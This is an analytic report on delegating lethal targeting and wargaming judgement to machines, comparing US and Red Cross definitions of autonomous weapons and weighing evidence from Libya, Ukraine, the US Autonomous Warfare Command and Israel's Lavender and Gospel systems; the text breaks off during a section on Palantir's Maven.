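# Delegating wargaming and lethal decisions to machines under military competition

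## What does it mean to delegate a military decision to a machine?

Delegating a military decision to a machine means letting the machine's output settle it. A rule may allow this, or the people in charge may keep formal authority over the decision but stop exercising it. The decisions covered here are of two kinds. The first is whom or what to attack, and some weapons already select targets using sensors and software. The second is strategic judgement about what an opponent will do next, whether to threaten or back down, and which plan to adopt. Officers make these judgements in wargames and on planning staffs, where armed forces now also use AI systems.

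States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members act by consensus. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that they still have no agreed definition of these weapons. It also reports US officials saying that competitors might compel the United States to develop such weapons by developing them first. Whether states will hand these decisions to machines is a separate question from how doing so would affect the risk that a crisis turns into war and the number of civilians who die.

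### One strike, step by step

An attack is a sequence of actions that soldiers call the "kill chain" or the "detect-to-engage" sequence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, lists functions in this sequence that a machine can take over, from tracking a possible target to timing the shot. A hypothetical case shows where these functions occur in the sequence. A brigade wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar that it believes is hidden somewhere in twenty kilometres of woods and farmland.

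Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect far more material than analysts can look through by hand, but militaries can delegate the search to software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It combines feeds from many sensors and uses image-recognition models to pick out vehicles and structures in them. Palantir claims that it also alerts users when a condition they have set is met.

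**Identify.** The object at the edge of the wood may be the radar, a decoy, or a farmer's trailer. An analyst can compare pictures and judge which it is, or a program can label it. If the label is wrong and nobody checks it, the later steps will be based on the mistake.

In the **decide** step, someone has to settle whether to attack, with what, when, and whether the law permits it. Software can generate and rank options, and a commander can accept the top one, choose another, or reject them all. If the brigade sends out a weapon that hunts for radars by itself, a person decides beforehand to release that kind of weapon over a given area, but nobody decides whether to attack a particular radar.

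To engage a target, a pilot can steer a drone by remote control until it hits, or pick the target and let software guide the drone over the last stretch (terminal guidance). Alternatively, the weapon can search the area and attack whatever matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle.

**Assessing** the strike means finding out whether it destroyed the radar and who else it hurt. A person can study the footage, or a program can compare images from before and after and propose a second strike.

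Real targeting doctrine is less tidy than this. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published versions into four phases, beginning with the objectives of the whole campaign, and stress that the phases overlap and can run backwards. They note that force is used only in the execution phase, but the decision to use it can originate there or in either of the preceding phases. Asking whether a human pulled the trigger therefore examines only one step in the process.

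### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe a person's role at the moment of attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon is fully autonomous and needs no human input after activation.

These phrases are looser than they sound. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to weapons the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. But an operator who selects a group of eight tanks has not approved each attack individually. A person "on the loop" can stop a weapon, but only if they have time to notice that it is going wrong.

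An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans, which a person then accepts or rejects. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Developers now train them on data instead. Blanchard and Bruun sort the systems' outputs into three kinds: descriptive (flagging the vehicles in an image), predictive (forecasting where the enemy will move) and prescriptive (recommending which target to attack first and with which weapon).

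In practice, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how an error leads to a death. Blanchard and Bruun describe the path from identification to engagement in an autonomous weapon as direct, so a false identification can kill at once. In a decision-support system the harm is indirect, because a person has to act on the mistake. How much protection that person provides depends on what they actually do with the system's proposal.

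Neither category is the same as "drone" or "AI". As the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026, remote operators make every targeting decision for many military drones, and some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence.

### Two definitions and one drone

The two most important definitions in the debate use nearly the same words. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Some quotations differ because the 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed the deletion, but it changes little because the directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises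 and can override, so an autonomous weapon in the American sense may have a human on the loop.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, also speaks of weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that "without human intervention" means that, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the force, based on a generalized target profile. The ICRC's main worry is that the user therefore cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

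Suppose a drone pilot sees a truck on the screen, marks it and presses a button. Jamming cuts the radio link a few seconds later, but the drone's software keeps tracking the truck and steers the drone into it. The drone is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, though many people would call it one because no human was in contact with it when it struck. The American directive lists terminal guidance among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, provided that an operator picked the target. The ICRC holds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

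If the truck instead drives under some trees and three similar trucks come out the other side, the software might lock on to whichever looks most like the stored image. The machine would then have determined which truck to target, although a person made the initial choice to target a truck. With the same hardware as before, the drone would have done something very close to selecting a target. Whether it counts as selecting one depends on how broadly one interprets the pilot's original choice.

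Under the American directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, even if the weapon chooses which tank to hit. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, tests this boundary with a drone swarm sent against a formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan finds no clear answer in the directive, which the Pentagon was reviewing as he wrote in July 2026, on whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one at a time.

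| Weapon | US definition | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself under supervision | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone that homes in on one truck a person marked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that picks among the tanks of one formation a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous, if a general profile triggers the attack |
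| Drone that attacks any tank of a given model in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The "probably" is an inference from the ICRC's wording, which does not discuss that case. But the table shows why nobody can give a single count of the world's autonomous weapons. Such weapons are old and common if the definition includes mines, but the list is much shorter if it excludes them and requires a search for targets by general type. Somebody who counts every drone with terminal guidance will report a revolutionary change, while somebody using either official definition will report a modest one from the same evidence. Nobody can check a claim that autonomous weapons are "already everywhere", or that they "do not yet exist", without knowing which definition it uses.

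### What the law requires of the person who attacks

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies whichever of these labels a weapon carries. Three of its rules apply to every strike. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only the combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, including calling off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed.

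In the invented case, an image classifier might help with distinction by separating a radar from a trailer more or less reliably. Proportionality is harder to delegate because somebody has to weigh the radar's military value against the danger to the family in the farmhouse next to it, and no sensor measures how the two compare. The ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for it.

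The ICRC also objects to saying that weapons make a "decision" at all, because a human always decides to launch. That is a fair correction to some of the marketing, but it doesn't resolve the problem. According to an ICRC position paper that predates the 2025 one, the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target. A person decides to attack but delegates the selection of the specific target to the weapon, which matches sensor data against a target profile.

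### Wargames, and the machines that play them

The nearest equivalent to a kill chain for strategic judgement is the wargame, a structured simulation of conflict in which players make decisions and see their consequences. Armed forces run wargames to train officers and try out plans. Each player makes the decisions for one side, and an adjudicator decides what happens after the players have moved. If one player sends a carrier through a strait where the other has a submarine waiting, the adjudicator rules whether the carrier sinks. The adjudicator therefore has a lot of influence over what players learn, because a different ruling could lead them to draw the opposite lesson from the same move.

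A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers, reasons and acts by producing text. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is one example.

Such a model can fill either role, since both consist largely of reading a situation and writing down what comes next. It can also do ordinary staff work. Wood and colleagues report that vendors advertise language models for drafting briefings and reports, though this doesn't establish that the models do it well. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public sign by April 2026 that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. It quotes Anthropic's statement that national security agencies use its models for "modeling and simulation" and "operational planning", among other things.

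A wargame doesn't fire any weapons, so delegation would happen afterward, when a staff adopts a plan because it did well in a simulation that machines played and judged, and nobody on the staff could explain why.

### Delegation by rule and delegation in practice

Formal delegation means that the rules let the machine decide. It leaves a written record, but that record can mislead. The American directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Congressional Research Service analysis, this requirement is met when a human assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". A person does not have to approve each shot, though readers often think the directive promises this. A government can thus delegate the selection of targets and truthfully say that humans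 exercise judgement over force, because they exercise it in the earlier, more general decision to deploy the weapon.

A decision can also be delegated in practice, when the rules require a human to make it but that person approves the machine's proposal without judging it. An officer might have a queue of proposed targets and twenty seconds for each, and see a label and coordinates but not the images behind them. This officer is formally in the loop, but may become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

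Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, applies the term when people monitor a system less than its accuracy and the importance of the task warrant. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of bias. An officer who accepts ninety-nine proposals out of a hundred has judged well if only the rejected one was wrong. It matters more whether the officer would have caught a bad proposal, which depends on how much time and information the officer had and on what happens to officers who say no. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because a machine gave it.

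Researchers can look for formal delegation in directives and weapon specifications, but delegation in practice shows up only in records of how long people reviewed the machine's output and how often they disagreed with it, which outsiders rarely see. According to Anews, public information about autonomous weapons does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack.

Each can also make the other harder to see. Suppose software finds the radar, labels it and puts it at the top of a list, an officer approves it in a few seconds, and a drone flies the last kilometre alone. Under both the American and ICRC definitions, no autonomous weapon took part, and the rules kept a human in the loop throughout, but the machine's output may still have determined the decision to strike.

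## How far have armed forces let weapons choose their own targets?

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action have been in service for more than forty years. For most of that time they caused little controversy, because armed forces limited them to a narrow range of targets. The US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, is a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles and aircraft closing on a ship. In automatic mode it detects an object and fires if the object's speed and course fit an attack, while the crew watches and can stop it. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so an officer who had to approve each burst would usually be too late. The US Army later put the same gun on trailers to defend bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells.

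Israel's Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, leaves more to the machine. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. A crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy air defences, and it dives on a radar whose signal matches one on its stored list. Nobody picks the particular radar, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon under both the American and the Red Cross definitions. Its range of targets is narrow because hardly anything except an air-defence radar emits such a signal, but its sensor cannot tell who is standing next to the radar.

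The newer weapons look for targets with a camera, which makes it much harder to tell military targets from civilian ones, since a civilian truck can look much like a military one. The problem is milder in air defence over Ukraine, where civil flights stopped in 2022. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports more than a dozen gun turrets with computer vision near Kyiv, and Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* credits such turrets with several interceptions. We can't tell from automated aiming alone whether a soldier approves each burst.

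### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described a March 2020 offensive near Tripoli in which forces backing the UN-recognised government routed troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. In a passage reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel wrote that these weapons had "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability" because they could attack without a data link to their operator.

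Zachary Kallenborn, who researches unconventional weapons, wrote that such an event would be "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted him but cautioned that it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers, though the panel implied that it probably had.

The panel's evidence is weaker than its wording suggests, and it doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 selected a human target by itself, still less that it killed one. The word "or" leaves open whether ordinary remotely piloted drones did the hunting, and the "significant casualties" came from both kinds of weapon together, as the ICRC's casebook recounts. Operators can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, as KPBS (2021) noted at the time, so finding one on the battlefield doesn't reveal which mode it was in. The remark about the data link describes only what the weapon was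 able to do.

### What happens when the radio link dies

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, where most drones called AI drones have terminal guidance. They are used because of jamming. Both armies create so much radio noise at the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

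As a drone approaches its target, it moves away from its pilot and closer to the defender's jammers, so its control link is weakest when the pilot most needs it. Over open ground, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance. A drone ten kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power receives the jammer's signal 400 times more strongly than the pilot's.

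Terminal guidance lets a drone keep following its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link, according to an account by the British outlet Forces News relayed in VPK.name's *Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ* ("Ukraine is leading the AI race"). The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and presses a lock button, and the onboard computer stores the object's outline, colour and texture. When jamming cuts the link, an ordinary drone goes out of control or flies to a preset point, but one with target lock compares each new camera frame with the stored pattern and steers to keep the match in the centre. Near the end, it also allows for its closing speed and the target's movement. According to the account, the software can also recognise vehicles under nets and hit weak spots such as the gap below a tank's turret. These tasks are much harder than following a truck along an open road, and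 a description of the method doesn't show how often the software succeeds at them.

In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. During that time, the software steers towards a target that a person has already chosen, and the ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, likewise found in June that people still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch.

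Other news reports don't make this distinction clearly. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), published the same month, described AI-guided drones as increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. That may be true of some drones, but a drone using terminal guidance to reach a marked target doesn't choose the target itself.

The limits of terminal guidance also give both armies a reason to automate targeting further, because the drone needs its link until the pilot has found and marked a target. A jammer that reaches two kilometres therefore defeats a drone that can lock on only from 500 metres. One solution is to protect the link. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. It also has drones that relay each other's signals, and it came to depend on these more after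 SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. The other solution is to have the drone find its target without a link, which also hides the operator because the enemy has no transmission to trace.

### Claimed hit rates

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a target-lock module called the TFL-1 that fits onto other firms' drones. Hindustan Times reports the company's own claims that the module costs from $150, adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone, and raises hit rates two to five times. If these claims hold, each hit would cost a little over half as much as before at double the hit rate, and less than a quarter as much at five times the rate. But it's unclear how often the drones hit their targets without knowing the starting rate, since a doubling could mean going from one hit in twenty to one in ten, or from four in ten to eight in ten.

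Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. This is decent evidence that the technology has spread, but it is no evidence about accuracy, because the count would also rise tenfold if Ukraine flew ten times as many guided drones at the same hit rate. The figure also doesn't show how often weapons selected their own targets, since the ministry was counting the use of guidance.

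### Drones said to search for themselves

There are more reports of drones selecting their own targets than proof that they do. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone from the Lviv firm Twist Robotics, uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. If it strikes without anyone confirming the target, it is an autonomous weapon under both official definitions. However, the list of categories only shows what the software can recognise, and a pilot could use the same list to highlight vehicles on a screen. The newspaper was more cautious about Russia's Lancet, which Russia "is thought to" use for autonomous strikes, with the level of human involvement unclear.

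Ukrainian units flew the Bumblebee drone in 2025. Online.ua's *A monster has been created*, summarising New York Times reporting, describes Bumblebees that take off, reach an enemy position, recognise Russian targets and strike them on their own. Yet it also calls drones of this kind semi-autonomous. Nazar Bihun, a physicist who writes targeting software, told the newspaper, "I think we've created a monster".

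Ukraine's military intelligence says that an Nvidia chip handles flight and target selection in the V2U, a Russian drone. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the drone compares live camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so it can navigate while Ukraine jams satellite positioning. Ukrainian forces also intercepted another Russian drone, the MS001, in the Sumy region, with a chip from the same family. A drone could carry such a chip only for navigation, so finding one doesn't prove that the drone selects its own targets.

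Specialists in Ukraine tend to say that full autonomy is still some way off, but they may mean something different by the term. One expert said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that the operator would remain necessary, and warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could endanger friendly troops or civilians after a system error. He added that the operator would probably guide the drone to the area, and that the drone would search for and identify the target independently if contact failed. A drone that then attacks the target is an autonomous weapon under either official definition.

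Two Ukrainian drones that hit an oil facility in Latvia on 7 May 2026 may have picked the wrong target themselves. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory within the Latvian military was that the drones, meant for a Russian oil facility, had locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, perhaps after jamming confused them. Interference with navigation could also have sent them there without any target recognition.

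### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone picking its own target is a Russian strike on 6 July 2026. About six small fixed-wing Molniya drones flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation in August. The fullest summary is *NYT* (2026) by Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile.

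Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators reasoned from the fact that the drones carried cameras but emitted no radio signals and had no antennas for reaching an operator. Inside such drones the investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer for hobbyists and robotics firms that sells from $249. The module was not encrypted, so specialists could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code that, they said, listed the kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

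The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. They don't prove that the software selected a target, because a drone can also follow terrain images to fixed coordinates and explode there. The evidence for selection comes from the code, which Ukrainian specialists read, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Some of the evidence has outside support. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that journalists photographed the modules in two drones that had come down largely intact, and that Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were its product. Meduza noted that neither drone was the one that killed the three people. So there is good evidence that Russia flies drones built to select targets, and somewhat weaker evidence that this one was doing so when it crashed.

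Even if the investigators are right, it is uncertain how much the machine chose. The Insider and Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, a Romanian report on the same investigation, say that operators aimed the drone at that petrol station and the software then picked what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. An American lawyer could plausibly call that semi-autonomous, since a person chose the station and the machine chose a spot within it. Hindustan Times says that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target, in which case the machine chose the target. The Red Cross would probably count both versions as autonomous, since a general image of a propane tank set off the attack.

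The drone killed the civilians because it failed to get around a building, not because it mistook them for soldiers, the failure that critics of these weapons mention most. A person flying it by video might or might not have avoided the wall, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit it too. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Digi24's version of her remarks she said only that it could be the first.

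According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing such systems in occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from them. A few months earlier, Fedorov had called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" in an interview carried in Bulgarian in Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*. The same profile judged AI in Ukraine's weapons to be at an early stage, mainly useful for helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank, and reported that some commanders thought Fedorov's plans were out of touch with conditions in the trenches.

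### The American build-up

The United States has gone furthest in reorganising its forces around unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money, equipment and personnel that the Army or Navy holds. To prepare for the command, he created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort under Owen West, head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Three months earlier, he had put the department's unmanned programmes under a single office.

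In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser explained how they would choose what to buy: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, noted that the letter gave no starting date for operational testing. On 1 October, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the service to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance and "autonomous fires", among other things, so that it could field them by fiscal year 2028.

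A memo of 30 November clarified the command's timetable, as Vincent (2026) reported two days later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser want the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. They set deadlines of 4 December for guidance to the forces, 31 December for talks with Congress about the new powers, and 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee for commander.

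Much of this depends on people outside the Pentagon. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law, but according to National Law Review, a legal news site, the president can establish one under section 161 of Title 10 of the US Code if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It cites Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019. That precedent makes the second reading more convincing for the command itself. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation.

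A Senate committee has included a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in its draft defense bill for fiscal 2027, with its own budget line but narrower powers to buy equipment. When National Law Review published its article, only the Senate version of the bill included the command. West and Strasiser have prepared for the possibility that Congress does not act. In that case, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". A command could therefore open on time but with less power than Hegseth announced. The office for unmanned systems does not need approval from Congress and is already operating.

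None of these documents makes clear how much the weapons will decide. The phrase "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" in the command's approved mission covers remotely piloted boats as well as drones that search for targets by themselves. In the most advanced American programme that Hindustan Times describes, the Air Force ordered two models of uncrewed jet into production in June 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and aims for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level tactical orders in flight, and its software carried them out. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous, but the YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight, so a later program could let it decide more without any visible change to the jet.

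### China, Israel and Britain

Public evidence about China is poor. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones, and a researcher at a Chinese military university said that the drones could plan new flight paths when jammed. Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified this. Even if true, the researcher's claim is about choosing routes rather than targets, although one soldier could hardly approve 200 attacks one at a time.

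Recent reporting on Israel is mostly about software such as Lavender, which proposes targets for a person to approve. Harpy is still the clearest Israeli example of a weapon that selects its own targets.

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 Britain told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but also that forces need to be able to take that person "out of the loop when required", since adversaries would not care about having one. He said this was consistent with existing policy.

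Carns may be right. He also said that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". This is consistent with the statement to the UN, which defined full autonomy as the absence of context-appropriate human involvement, because a person who launches the missile may count as involved. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could heavily strain the law on responsibility and civilian protection.

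The change of prime minister that summer brought more money and data but did not change the official wording. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) puts planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030, and reports that in August Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's battlefield data for training military AI. In a parliamentary answer covered in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. He gave no sign of adopting the exception that Carns had wanted.

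| System | What it decides | Human role | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese drone swarm | Flight paths under jamming | One soldier controls more than 200 drones | Weak: state television, unverified |
| YFQ-44A uncrewed jet (US) | How to carry out a pilot's orders | Pilot gives high-level directives | Fair: Air Force statements about test flights |
| Target-lock drones (Ukraine, Russia) | Steering over the last stretch | Pilot finds and marks the target | Strong for wide use; hit rates are claims by a seller |
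| Gun turrets near Kyiv | Aiming, perhaps also firing | Unclear | Fair for the shoot-downs, weak for the degree of autonomy |
| Phalanx (US) | Which incoming missile or aircraft to shoot, and when | Crew switches on automatic mode and can stop it | Strong: decades of service |
| Harpy (Israel) | Which radar in an area to hit | Crew chooses the area and launches | Strong for the design |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Possibly which convoy or soldiers to attack | Unclear; it also flies by hand | Weak: one ambiguous passage |
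| Saker Scout (Ukraine) | Possibly which vehicle or soldiers to hit, from preset categories | Unclear for each strike | Weak: press description of a capability |
| Lancet (Russia) | Possibly which target to hit | Unclear | Weak: outside suspicion |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia (Russia) | What to hit at or near a petrol station | Operators set the destination | Fairly strong: hardware and code, mostly through Ukrainian officials |
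| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Which target to attack | Unclear | Weak: a former minister's statement |

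## Does a person who approves a machine's targets still decide?

Israel and the United States both say that a person approves every target their software proposes. Their statements identify who gives the order, but don't show whether that person could have noticed and stopped a mistake in the proposal.

### From intercepted calls to a target list

The most detailed public account of such software concerns Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. Unit 8200 keeps a store called "the pool", which holds intercepted calls and messages, drone and satellite pictures, and other data about the people of Gaza and where they live.

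Software first links these records, connecting a phone number to its owner's name, address, contacts and chat groups. A program called Lavender then gives each person a percentage score for how likely he is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The score rises if he shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changes his phone number or address, or appears in Hamas files. Other programs look for tunnels and rockets by comparing years of satellite pictures, and engineers trained one to spot a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) gathers the estimates so that analysts can search them. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank".

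To turn scores into a list, somebody has to set the score above which a person counts as a suspect, and that choice decides thousands of cases at once. Suppose a population of a million adults includes 30,000 militants and 970,000 civilians, and a program flags 90 percent of the militants and 1 percent of the civilians. The list will contain 27,000 militants and 9,700 civilians. Although the program was right about 99 percent of civilians, they make up more than a quarter of the list.

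If Israeli officers are right, the machine produces targets far faster than analysts did. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day.

### Twenty seconds

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’* (2024), drew on testimony from Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that the Lavender software had marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the software's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence, according to passages that Longreads (2024) reprinted. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that he and his colleagues normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, though they knew the system made errors in about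 10 percent of cases.

If a tenth of the people on the list were there by mistake, that makes 3,700 people. The figure is rough because the published passages don't explain the method for counting errors, and some of those people had a loose connection to a militant group.

What an officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. According to Common Dreams, an officer whom Abraham calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". Checking that the target is male catches none of these errors, however long the officer spends on it. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a targeted man had gone home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

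The IDF rejected this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It said the software is only a tool for analysts, who must examine each target independently. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom soldiers may attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

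The Post's later reporting contradicts the denial about prediction. Three people familiar with the systems described the scores to the newspaper, so two investigations have now reported the scoring. The 20-second figure is less certain. The Post found that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of American cadets, cites the Post and concludes that the early reports of strikes approved in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

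That conclusion goes further than the Post's evidence. The same investigation reports that the IDF had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all. Another person said that "in the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half," that they then sometimes cut all of it, and that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. The quality of review most likely varied a great deal between units and weeks, with some officers investigating and others approving a name on a list. Nobody outside the IDF knows how many did each. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise points out that outsiders can't fully verify any of the reported claims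 unless the IDF opens its systems.

The Post also found that daily reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. A commander who would have questioned a machine's recommendation more closely couldn't tell when he was reading one. Software also estimated how many civilians a strike would endanger, using drone footage and the phones connected to nearby masts. The officer weighing proportionality could therefore depend on machines to estimate both the target's value and the danger to civilians.

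### Maven in the Iran campaign

The American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture for commanders, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, and people use it from the first intelligence reports to the later reviews of a target. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with twenty people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. *What is Human in Judgment?* rightly cites this comparison as evidence of efficiency, but most of the people no longer involved might have noticed a problem.

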